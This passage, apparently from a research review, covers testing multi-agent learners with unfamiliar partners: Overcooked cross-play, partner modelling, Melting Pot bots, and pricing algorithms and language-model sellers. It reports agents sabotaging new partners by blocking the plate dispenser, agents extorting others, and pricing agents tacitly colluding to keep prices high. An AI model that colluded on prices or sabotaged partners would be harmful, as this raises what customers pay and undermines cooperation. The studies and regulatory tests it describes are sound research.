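| With sensible partners chosen for high regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary reduced every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, so its results do not distinguish between the agents. The search for the lowest score missed a serious weakness in the self-play agent that the search for the largest regret found. A good score against one search is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no weaknesses, because the search may have missed them.

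The rule has a gap if we take it literally. In a kitchen where neither cook can make a soup alone, every policy, including blocking the delivery counter, is a best response to a partner that stands still, because nothing the other cook does matters. Searching for regret gives some protection, because no other agent could do well with a saboteur either. Lauffer and colleagues also acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to produce a truly sensible partner.

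Self-sabotage can also distort cross-play results. Some programs produce varied partners by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own team and badly with others. In the cramped kitchen, agents from two such programs scored 220 and 240 with their own partners but about 2 or less with others, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their new partners from finishing. From the scores alone, this sabotage looks like a clash of conventions. When Lauffer and colleagues added their rule to one of the programs, its agents scored 240 both with their own partners and with others. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) lets agents end an episode early by leaving the arena, and measures sabotage directly by counting how often they leave when paired with unfamiliar partners.

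### When agents learn to model their partners

An agent that moves clockwise with everyone has not learned to tell its partners apart. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated what leads an agent to learn to distinguish its partners. They trained agents in Overcooked using recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The agents were rewarded for serving soup and, early in training, for steps such as putting onions in the pot, but not directly for modelling their partners. The partners varied in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could not see these speeds directly, but it could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

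The researchers then trained a simple program, called a linear probe, to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probe did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the agent spent time with the partner. It was most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign them jobs. It did much worse for agents that had met the same variety of partners but had no control over them and, slightly surprisingly, even worse than for agents that had trained with only one partner. Training with varied partners was evidently not enough by itself, and the agent also needed to be able to use what it learned about them.

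The behavioural evidence is more important than the probe results, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. In one test, the researchers swapped the agent's partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The first partner prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly, and the second did the reverse. Soup production dropped after the swap and then recovered, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. These agents had experienced swaps in training, but at unpredictable times and in only about half of episodes.

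Even agents that could sense only their own square of the kitchen adapted to new partners, which ranged from competent to almost entirely random. Agents that had trained with varied partners served an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents with no memory. All the evidence comes from Overcooked. For the main tests, the researchers picked the best of five training runs in each kitchen, so the results do not show how reliably this kind of training produces partner modelling.

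Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that variety among co-players also matters in a game with conflicting interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played 100 rounds per episode, half the time against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy drawn at random. They had to infer whom they were facing from the other player's moves. When the researchers froze agents that had trained against the randomly drawn strategies and tested them against particular fixed ones, the agents moved towards the best response within one episode.

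Agents from the mixed training learned to cooperate with one another. Agents trained without the random strategies, or told at the start whom they were playing, learned to defect. Weis and colleagues explain this by the agents' tendency to adapt to their partners. A new agent trained against an adaptive agent whose weights were frozen learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Their cooperation is therefore compatible with each agent seeking only its own reward.

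In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues studied what an agent does in the same situation with different partners. They trained it in many Overcooked kitchens with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of training, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game. A probe could identify the partner's training stage from the agent's memory, with accuracy increasing during the episode. The same probing method did not work on an agent trained by self-play.

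The researchers then examined a moment when the agent held an onion and could choose between two pots. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the nearest pot, apparently relying on its partner to add another. With a less skilled partner, it tended to use the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup. We would expect this from an agent that optimises for soup and has estimated how much help it will get. However, the researchers compared moments from separate games, so the agent's memory held a different history each time. Rewinding one game and replacing only the agent's record of its partner's earlier moves would be a stricter test of whether its estimate of the partner changed its choice.

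## Do pricing algorithms that learned to collude still collude with unfamiliar rivals?

When economists pair a pricing algorithm that learned to collude with an equally well-trained but unfamiliar rival, prices fall to about the competitive level. When they instead keep the familiar rival and force it to cut its price once, the algorithm responds much as a member of a cartel would.

### The pricing game

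Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers. In every period, both sellers set a price at the same moment. Each product costs 1 to make. If the prices are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, seller 1 sells the quantity

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and earns (*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)*q*<sub>1</sub>. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product.

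In a single period, the competitive price is about 1.47, because 1.47 is the best response to a rival charging 1.47. Each seller then earns 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. But if both sellers charge 1.93, either can raise its profit to 0.41 for one period by cutting its price to 1.65, while its rival's profit falls to 0.19.

The collusion index shows how far average profit *π* has moved from the competitive level *π*<sup>N</sup> towards the monopoly level *π*<sup>M</sup>:

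$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

If each seller earns 0.320, for example, the index is (0.320 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or 0.85.

The sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future profit from each price in each situation and updates one entry after every choice. They usually picked the price with the highest estimate and tried random prices less and less often. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 available prices, each seller had 225 situations and 3,375 entries to learn. Each was rewarded only for its own profit, and they could not communicate. Training ended when neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods. By then the index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning settings, and averaged 0.85 over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment.

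### Forcing a price cut

High prices can also result from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which algorithms raised prices by restricting output, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and so could not punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices.

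To look for such a scheme, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for one period and then let it return to its own policy. The rival followed its learned policy throughout. In runs where both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller that made the cut gained at first but lost 3–4% of its discounted profit overall. Across all runs, the punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

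Calvano and colleagues read this as real collusion because it explains why neither seller undercuts the other. After a small forced cut, both prices dropped below the forced price before recovering, which is hard to explain if the sellers were drifting back to their usual prices. The index was close to the competitive level when the sellers had no memory, and fell to 0.16 when they cared much less about future profit. In about half the runs, each seller's policy was an exact best response to the other's, and on average the sellers earned only 0.2% less than they would have with a best response.

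Later studies have repeated the test in other markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), where demand varied at random, every possible undercut lowered the seller's profit. The results are weaker in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which tests learners that store and reuse past experience. After 50,000 steps, only about 36% of deviations were unprofitable, although the profitable ones gained at most 1%. After 10,000 steps, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% were unprofitable. Since no price cut is profitable at the competitive price, an unprofitable cut is evidence of collusion only if prices were already high.

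In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) replicated the original result and then forced one seller to raise its price instead. Its rival could have gained customers by keeping its own price, but it cut its price here too. Grondin and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may have learned to return to their usual prices after any shock, rather than to collude.

Even a rule as crude as "cut the price whenever last period's prices were unusual" would still deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues describe the learned policies similarly, as punishing any move away from the usual pair of prices. The price-rise test therefore doesn't contradict their main finding, but it counts against the idea that the algorithms pursue high joint profit. A seller with that aim would have no reason to start a price war when its rival raised its price.

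### Replacing the rival

Calvano and colleagues also paired sellers from different runs. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific".

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) studied this more systematically in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained 250 pairs of Q-learners at each of eight production costs. Then, in a form of cross-play, they froze the policies, paired sellers from runs that differed only in their seed, and started each new pair from random prices. The average index in training had been between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost. In the new pairs, profits were at about the competitive level over the first 1,000 periods and stayed there once prices had settled.

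The researchers also paired sellers with different costs, though each had trained with a rival whose costs matched its own. The index was 72% lower on average than in training. A smaller available profit can't explain the drop, because the researchers had set demand so that the competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every cost. Surprisingly, the index fell most when the sellers' costs were equal or nearly equal. When costs differed more, the seller with lower costs often earned a high profit, which raised the average.

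A small example shows how sellers can pass the forced-cut test and still fail with a stranger. Suppose three prices are available, and two training runs produce these rules:

| Prices last period | Seller from run A charges | Seller from run B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Both 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Both 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Any other combination | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In each run, both sellers normally charge 1.9. If one cuts its price, both charge 1.5 in the next period. The sellers in run A then go straight back to 1.9, while those in run B go to 1.7 first. With the demand formula above, no one-period cut is profitable in either run.

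When a seller from run A faces one from run B, they keep charging 1.9 if they start there, but after a single price cut they never return to it. Instead, they alternate between both charging 1.5 and A charging 1.9 while B charges 1.7. The index falls from almost 1 to 0.45. Of the nine possible starting combinations, only one leads to lasting high prices.

The real policies are much more complicated, but Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch. They mixed sellers from two pairs that had settled on the same high price in training. Prices could then settle at several levels, none of which was the original high price. Sellers return to high prices after a price war by following a convention, and sellers trained with different partners have usually learned different conventions.

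### Learning again and seeing less

The sellers could learn to collude again. When Calvano and colleagues let their re-paired sellers keep updating their tables, profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to the original level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return, but slowly, and their original training had taken over 2 million periods on average. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, 2 million periods would take 38 years.

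What the agent optimises therefore depends on whether we mean the frozen policy or the learning algorithm. The frozen policy is a set of responses fitted to one rival's habits, and it does not produce high joint profit with other rivals. The learning algorithm adjusts those responses to raise the seller's own profit, which leads back to collusion given enough time. Neither the policy nor the algorithm needs to be optimising joint profit to produce these results.

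Eschenbaum and colleagues then trained sellers that could see only their own previous price. When production costs were higher, these sellers also reached high prices, and their profits against rivals they had not trained with were almost identical to those in training. Because they could not see a rival's price, their policies could not depend on how a particular rival behaved.

But it cannot punish a price cut either. These sellers would keep prices high among strangers without meeting Harrington's definition of collusion, so the two tests come apart in the opposite direction:

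| What the seller sees | Response to a rival's price cut | Profits with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Both previous prices | Punishes it, then returns to high prices | About competitive |
| Only its own previous price | None | About the same as in training |

The sellers with restricted information did worse when they continued to learn than when their policies were frozen, possibly because each discovered that undercutting went unpunished.

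A rival may also use a different learning method. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, studied algorithms that learn throughout and mostly observe only their own profit. Lasting high prices appeared only when all the sellers used the same version of certain algorithms. When the researchers mixed algorithms, prices quickly became competitive, even though the algorithms kept learning.

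### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that researchers became interested in language models as sellers because earlier pricing algorithms needed long training and competitors could exploit them. A language model can start with a short instruction and adjust its prices as it reads the market's history. The models in the following studies had not trained with their rivals, so the closest thing to a familiar rival is a copy of the same model.

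In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1, both told to value long-run profit, charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10% when one copy cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to past prices. Against Q-learners, it was 2% if the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 8% if it kept learning. A smaller language model made little difference, at 21%. Some of these drops may be sensible responses, because an agent that charges a high price loses customers if its rival doesn't do the same.

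Unfamiliar models do not always lower prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and ran every combination 20 times, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to a minimum. The index was 0.79 with four copies of Claude and 0.72 with four copies of Gemini, but 0.92 with two of each. With one seller from each company, it was 0.02. Overall, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

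There was little sign that punishment kept prices high. After the first 30 periods, Claude lowered its own price in response to only 18% of new undercuts, and Gemini did so for 22%. These undercuts arose in ordinary play, so forcing them at random would be a cleaner test.

Some prices were too high even for a cartel. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than half the competitive profit. This looks much more like habit than the pursuit of joint or individual profit. In the all-GPT markets, the average price was 2.62 and the index was −0.15. A low index can therefore mean that prices are too high, so testers need to report prices as well as profits.

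How a company sets up a model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Copies of a model kept prices high if they saw the full price history and chose a new price every period. They moved towards competition if they saw summaries of their own results and periodically chose a range of prices and a probability for each. In a related market, hiding the rival's price was one of the changes that lowered prices most. For the Q-learners, by contrast, hiding it had made high prices carry over to unfamiliar rivals.

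The language models that saw the full history also behaved differently with different rivals. One faced a rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it otherwise. The model matched the rule's price from the third period, and both prices reached the maximum by period 21. Another model faced a learner that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The learner kept its price just below the model's and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The model stopped charging a high price after about 200 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a company deploys a model as well as the model and its instructions.

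### What regulators could infer

Competition law generally treats collusion as illegal only if firms have agreed to it, but two algorithms can collude without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand access to suspect algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. To find out whether two sellers deter each other from competing, an authority should force price cuts in the pair that actually shares the market. Replacing one seller with an unfamiliar rival would show whether the other's policy also keeps prices high against other sellers. However, competitive prices in that test would not clear the original pair, which may have learned to collude only with each other.

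Evidence from real markets fits the idea that collusion depends on both sellers. A study described in a 2025 survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software. Lee notes that margins did not rise when only one station adopted it. Grondin and colleagues caution that such studies cannot separate the effects of collusion from those of introducing better pricing models.

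Eschenbaum and colleagues want regulators to look for coordination before the algorithms reach the market, since firms could agree on what their algorithms observe and then train them separately. Grondin and colleagues cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that existing rules cover agreements to use the same pre-trained algorithm or the same settings. However, if firms independently adopted the same restrictions on what their algorithms observe, the algorithms might keep prices high without any agreement and without punishing price cuts. Forcing one algorithm to cut its price would then reveal no collusion, even though customers were paying more.

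## How does Melting Pot test agents among strangers?

Most of the strangers in the pricing studies were trained in the same kind of way as the sellers under test, so nobody chose how they would behave. DeepMind's Melting Pot suite instead supplies strangers built to behave in particular ways, such as never helping with shared work or helping only when others do.

Leibo and colleagues wanted a standard test for multi-agent learning that, like those in image recognition, uses material kept out of training. They note that building a new test environment for a single agent is like designing a new computer game. With several agents, however, testers can keep the same game and change only the other players.

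### From a game to a test

The physical part of a game is its substrate, which includes the map, the objects on it and the rules for how they move and change. The background population consists of held-out co-players, or bots. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, which researchers use only for testing. A test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents in the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like.
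2. They freeze the agents' policies.
3. The testing program fills some of the players' places with agents from the trained group, called the focal population, and the rest with bots.
4. The program averages the returns of the focal players.

The agents know the substrate from training, so a poor score cannot be due to an unfamiliar map. Researchers may show agents their co-players' observations and rewards during training, but not during the test. The only restriction on training is that researchers may not train agents on the test scenarios.

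The score is called the focal per-capita return:

$$\bar R(f \mid \mathcal M, c, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb E\big[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N \mid \mathcal M)\big], \qquad \pi_i \sim \begin{cases} f & \text{if } c_i = 1\\ g & \text{if } c_i = 0\end{cases}$$

Here 𝓜 is the substrate, which has places for *N* players. The focal population *f* and the background population *g* are the two pools from which the program draws policies. For each place *i*, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if a focal player takes it and 0 if a bot does, and *m* is the number of focal players. *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the return of player *i*, whose policy is *π*<sub>*i*</sub>, and 𝔼 is the average over the policies the program might draw. Multiplying by *c*<sub>*i*</sub> leaves the bots' returns out of the sum, though Leibo and colleagues record them separately.

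If six focal players collect 30, 40, 50, 20, 60 and 40 apples, the score is their average, 40, however many apples the bot beside them collects. A single focal player gets the highest possible score by playing a best response to the bots. Several focal players also have to deal with one another, so a poor score may come from problems between them.

The program draws each focal player independently, which penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together on a task that needs some of them to clean a river, and two learn to always clean while the other five never do. If a test has four focal places, the chance that the program draws no cleaner is (5/7)<sup>4</sup>, or 26%. Agents that can do whichever job needs doing avoid this problem.

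### Residents, visitors and copies

In resident mode, focal players outnumber bots, which tests whether the group's way of working together still succeeds with a few strangers present. In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal players, and a visitor usually needs to recognise what the majority does and respond to it. Some scenarios use equal numbers.

The same agents can score very differently in the two modes. In Pure Coordination, eight players gather tokens in three colours, and two players who meet earn more the better their tokens match. Agents that Leibo and colleagues trained with A3C, a well-established learning algorithm, averaged 4.4 in training and 4.0 when seven of them played with one stranger. A single agent visiting seven bots that all preferred the same colour averaged 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6, depending on the colour. Agents trained directly with those bots averaged between 3.2 and 3.7,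 so the visitors could have earned more. No colour is worth more than another in this game, so the visitors most likely kept to their old convention or failed to detect the new one. This weakness barely affected scores in the resident test, because seven players who share a convention mostly meet one another.

In the universalization test, the program draws one policy and gives it to every player, with no bots, to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?" This exposes agents that depend on others doing a different job. In one game, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of chemical reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for several players, averaged 237.9 in training and between 138.6 and 177.6 with bots, but only 1.5 with copies of themselves. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some of the agents had specialised and relied on others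 to behave in a particular way. As with the robots that learned to pass on different sides of a corridor, this failure does not show that the agents pursue the wrong goal.

### Clean Up, with a bot that reciprocates

In Clean Up, seven players share an orchard and a river, and they earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, until they stop growing altogether. Players can remove pollution only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but each player would rather pick apples while someone else cleans.

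One of the 2021 scenarios puts six focal players with a bot that cleans while at least one other player is cleaning, and otherwise tries to eat apples. A single cleaner cannot keep the river clean enough for apples to grow quickly, and two are usually most efficient. The focal players therefore do well if one of them is always cleaning, since the bot then joins in. An agent that pursues apples should clean when it sees nobody at the river, and can return to the orchard when another focal player takes over.

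Suppose instead that an agent trained with companions that always cleaned, and learned to stay in the orchard, a partner-specific proxy. If all six focal players have learned this proxy, none of them will clean, the bot won't either, and apples will stop growing.

Because a third cleaner is usually unnecessary, an agent may have learned a less obvious proxy, which is to leave the river whenever more than two players are there. This fails with a bot that cleans only when at least two others do. When two such agents start cleaning, the bot joins them. One agent then leaves, so the bot leaves too, and the remaining agent cannot keep up with the pollution. An agent that adjusted its behaviour to the supply of apples would keep cleaning alongside the other two.

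No single scenario is enough to identify the orchard habit, because with some co-players it is exactly the right behaviour:

| Co-players in the test | What earns the focal players most | Result of always staying in the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Four bots that nearly always clean | Eating apples | Very good |
| Four bots that alternate between cleaning and eating | Cleaning while the bots eat, and eating while they clean | Apples only from the bots' cleaning |
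| One bot that cleans if another player does | Keeping one focal player at the river | Few or no apples |
| Three bots that never clean | Cleaning, then hurrying back to eat | No apples |

Failing with the reciprocating bot doesn't prove that agents have learned a proxy either, because six agents that each want only their own apples may all wait for somebody else to clean. A tester could rule this out by putting one agent among six such bots, which clean only if the agent starts. Once it has cleaned briefly, all six bots join in and keep one another cleaning, so the agent can spend the rest of the episode eating. A failure might still reflect poor exploration, because the agent has to discover how the bots respond. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes a similar scenario, in which two agents visit five reciprocating bots that keep one another cleaning once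 enough players have started.

### How the bots are made

Most of the bots are reinforcement-learning agents too. The designers choose the behaviour they want, then look for a reward that produces it. They can base this reward on events in the simulation that the players may not be able to observe, which makes training a bot easier than training the agents under test. In Capture the Flag, for example, bots earned 1 for hitting an opponent, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it.

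A suitable reward can even make bots appear to have an ability that nobody knows how to train. In one harvesting game, two players have to guard the two entrances to a room and avoid overharvesting the apples inside. Leibo and colleagues wanted bots that would be good partners, but knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn to trust each other in this way. They therefore penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Although the bots learned only to stay on their own sides of the line, each guarded its own entrance and harvested its own half sustainably, so it looked like a trustworthy partner to a visitor.

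The agents a bot trains with can also shape its behaviour. In a game about claiming territory, the designers made bots aggressive by training them alongside agents rewarded for destruction, without changing the bots' own reward.

Finding one reward for conditional behaviour, such as cleaning only when others clean, is harder. For this the designers use what they call a puppet, an agent whose network receives a goal, such as cleaning or eating, as an extra input. During training the goal changes at random intervals, and the puppet earns reward for following the current one. The designers then write a short script that selects the goal during a test. For the reciprocating bot, the script amounts to "if enough other players are cleaning, clean; otherwise, eat".

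The bots also have to cope with unfamiliar players, since they first meet the focal population in the test. So the designers train them with at least some agents likely to behave like the focal players. Finally, they run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some familiar and some not, and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

These checks can miss mistakes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a log of the suite's updates, records that one Clean Up scenario released in June 2024 contained a "nice" version of a bot instead of the ordinary version. The developers listed the error as a known issue and fixed it in the next major update. Anyone who uses a scenario to test a hypothesis about an agent's goal therefore has good reason to watch some episodes and confirm that the bots behave as described.

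Bots made this way cover many behaviours that people can describe, including free-riding, taking turns, holding a grudge and insisting on one colour. They do not search for a particular agent's weaknesses, as the trained adversaries of Gleave and colleagues did. Suppose an agent in Clean Up stays in the orchard whenever it sees another player by the river, without checking whether that player is cleaning. If every bot that goes to the river also cleans, the agent will pass. To catch the problem, a tester would have to suspect it and build a bot that stands by the river and does nothing.

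### What the 2021 benchmark found

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in 21 games, for a billion steps per agent, using three algorithms, A3C, OPRE and the newer, general-purpose V-MPO. Except in purely competitive games, they also used each algorithm to train a second version of the agents that shared rewards with the other players, and so learned to raise the group's average return rather than their own.

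Raw returns can be misleading because an agent's return may come mostly from the bots' actions. In a cooking game, A3C agents earned nothing in training, but one of them averaged 211.7 when it joined three competent bots. An agent acting at random averaged 198.6. The researchers therefore rescaled the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst was often the random agent, and the best was often an "exploiter", an agent trained directly with that scenario's bots. For example, if the random agent earns 1.3, the exploiter 54.4 and the tested agent 20.8, the tested agent's rescaled score is (20.8 − 1.3)/(54.4 − 1.3), or 0.37.

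An exploiter is trained to approximate a best response, so the amount by which an agent scores below it is a rough measure of the agent's regret. The approximation is sometimes poor. Some bots were such strong opponents that the exploiters failed to learn anything useful, and in Clean Up, exploiters trained on their own reward did badly where they needed to cooperate with one another.

V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. Overall, agents trained on shared reward did worse in the tests than agents trained on their own reward. The table gives raw returns for V-MPO in four games. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag earns 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 if the other hunts hare, while hunting hare always earns 2. In the apple harvest, patches die if players pick every apple in them.

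| Game | Co-players | Agents trained on own reward | Agents trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | Two defectors joining six agents | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Stag hunt | Training partners | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| | Seven hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| | Seven stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 |
| Apple harvest | Training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | Two greedy bots joining 14 agents | 16.2 | 24.5 |
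| | Six greedy bots joining ten agents | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Clean Up | Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| | Four bots that nearly always clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| | One bot that cleans if another player does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| | Three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| | Copies of the same agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, sharing rewards more than doubled returns in training, but the advantage disappeared when two of the eight players were defectors. Leibo and colleagues argue that agents with shared rewards learn only how to cooperate while they train together, so defectors can exploit them. This also fits the result with hare hunters, because an agent that keeps hunting stag among them earns nothing.

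Agents trained to raise the average return of all the players also did worse among stag hunters, where nobody defects, so defection cannot explain that result. The scoring may be part of the reason, because the test counts only the visitor's own return. When two stag hunters meet, both earn 4, but the one that fires its beam first stays in the game while the other drops out for 200 steps. An agent trained on shared reward has much less reason to fire first than one trained on its own reward. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped pursuing the reward it was trained on.

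Leibo and colleagues also point out that shared reward makes learning harder. An agent that receives a seventh of everybody's apples cannot easily tell which of its actions helped, and it earns reward even when it does nothing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *SocialJax*, where they trained agents in a version of Clean Up with different degrees of sharing. The average return was 0 when agents valued only their own apples, 970 when they valued everyone's equally, and highest, at 1,780, when they valued another player's apple half as much as their own. The agents earned these returns with their training partners, so the results show that full sharing can hinder learning but not how the agents would do with strangers.

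Clean Up was an exception to the overall pattern in 2021, because only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than chance. With V-MPO, the agents trained on their own reward largely behaved as if they had the orchard habit. They collected no apples with training partners or with bots that never cleaned, but 280.5 when bots did the cleaning. They had never learned to keep the river clean and got no reward in training, so the habit was not a proxy that training had rewarded.

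Their score of 65.8 with the reciprocating bot is more puzzling, because a bot that cleans only when others do should not have helped agents that never cleaned. Perhaps an occasional cleaning action was enough to start the bot cleaning, or the bot did not follow its rule exactly. The agents trained on shared reward averaged 250.5 in the same scenario, more than they earned with their training partners and more than the 160.3 of the exploiter, which had practised with this bot. A comparison with either of those two baselines alone would not have shown how much room for improvement remained.

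The researchers trained each algorithm only once per game, so chance may account for some of the differences. But the other two algorithms showed the same contrast with defectors, hare hunters and six greedy bots, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Version 2.0 and later use

The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Google DeepMind now lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios. Version 2.0, released in 2022, added games in which players have different roles and replaced all the earlier scenarios and bots. In Clean Up, for example, the reciprocating bot now waits until two other players are cleaning, and a more suspicious version waits for three. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, even for games with the same name.

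Agapiou and colleagues repeated the benchmark with three training runs per game. The ranking changed, with an updated A3C first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. They think this was mainly because they had given A3C a component that adjusts for differences in reward size, which V-MPO already had in 2021. A technical change with no obvious connection to social behaviour may therefore have altered which algorithm seemed best at dealing with strangers.

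Agents trained on shared reward again did worse overall, but they did best in several games, including Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the open apple harvest. Whether sharing rewards makes agents less robust evidently depends on the game and the bots, which an average over the whole suite does not show.

The rescaled scores can also mislead. In Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In some cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it kept out of the competent bots' way.

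DeepMind added the scenarios from a 2023 contest, whose entries were later analysed in *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Ecosyste.ms dates version 2.4.0, the update that corrected the Clean Up bot, to December 2024. Researchers still use the suite, but not always to test agents with strangers, and a high return in a Melting Pot game is evidence about unfamiliar co-players only if the test included some. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests a single learner with unseen teammates and opponents. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents only in the original games and explicitly leaves out the test scenarios. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) uses Clean Up and other games to compare how well algorithms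 learn. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games to check whether a character's behaviour can be traced to its assigned persona.

The computing power required may be one reason researchers skip tests with strangers. Guo and colleagues report that training in Melting Pot can require more than 1,000 processors. Their alternative, SocialJax, has nine games based mainly on Melting Pot and trains agents at least 50 times as quickly. A billion steps of Coins take about three hours, compared with 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software. Their experiments measure returns in training and how payoffs change with the number of cooperators, but not scores with held-out bots. For language models, DeepMind researchers built a separate successor called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*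 (2025) uses it to test agents in situations described in words.

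## Does a high score among strangers show that an agent cooperates?

Melting Pot's score counts only what the focal players earn, so agents can score well by working with the strangers they meet or by taking from them. The organisers of a 2023 contest wanted to reward cooperation but ended up partly rewarding agents that took from strangers.

The contest was a joint project of the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) say it aimed to advance cooperative intelligence, by which they mean an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of co-player. They defined social welfare as the sum of all the players' returns, including those of the strangers, but did not rank the entries by this sum.

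### Four games and 51 hidden scenarios

The organisers chose four games in which players have partly conflicting interests:

| Game | Players | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | Collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then play a round with someone nearby |
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster the more common their colour is, though players prefer different colours |
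| Territory | 9 | Claim walls by painting them, starting from separate rooms |

In Territory, a player who claims a wall receives reward for as long as they hold it. Players can also fire a beam at one another. A player hit twice leaves the game for good, and others can then claim their walls.

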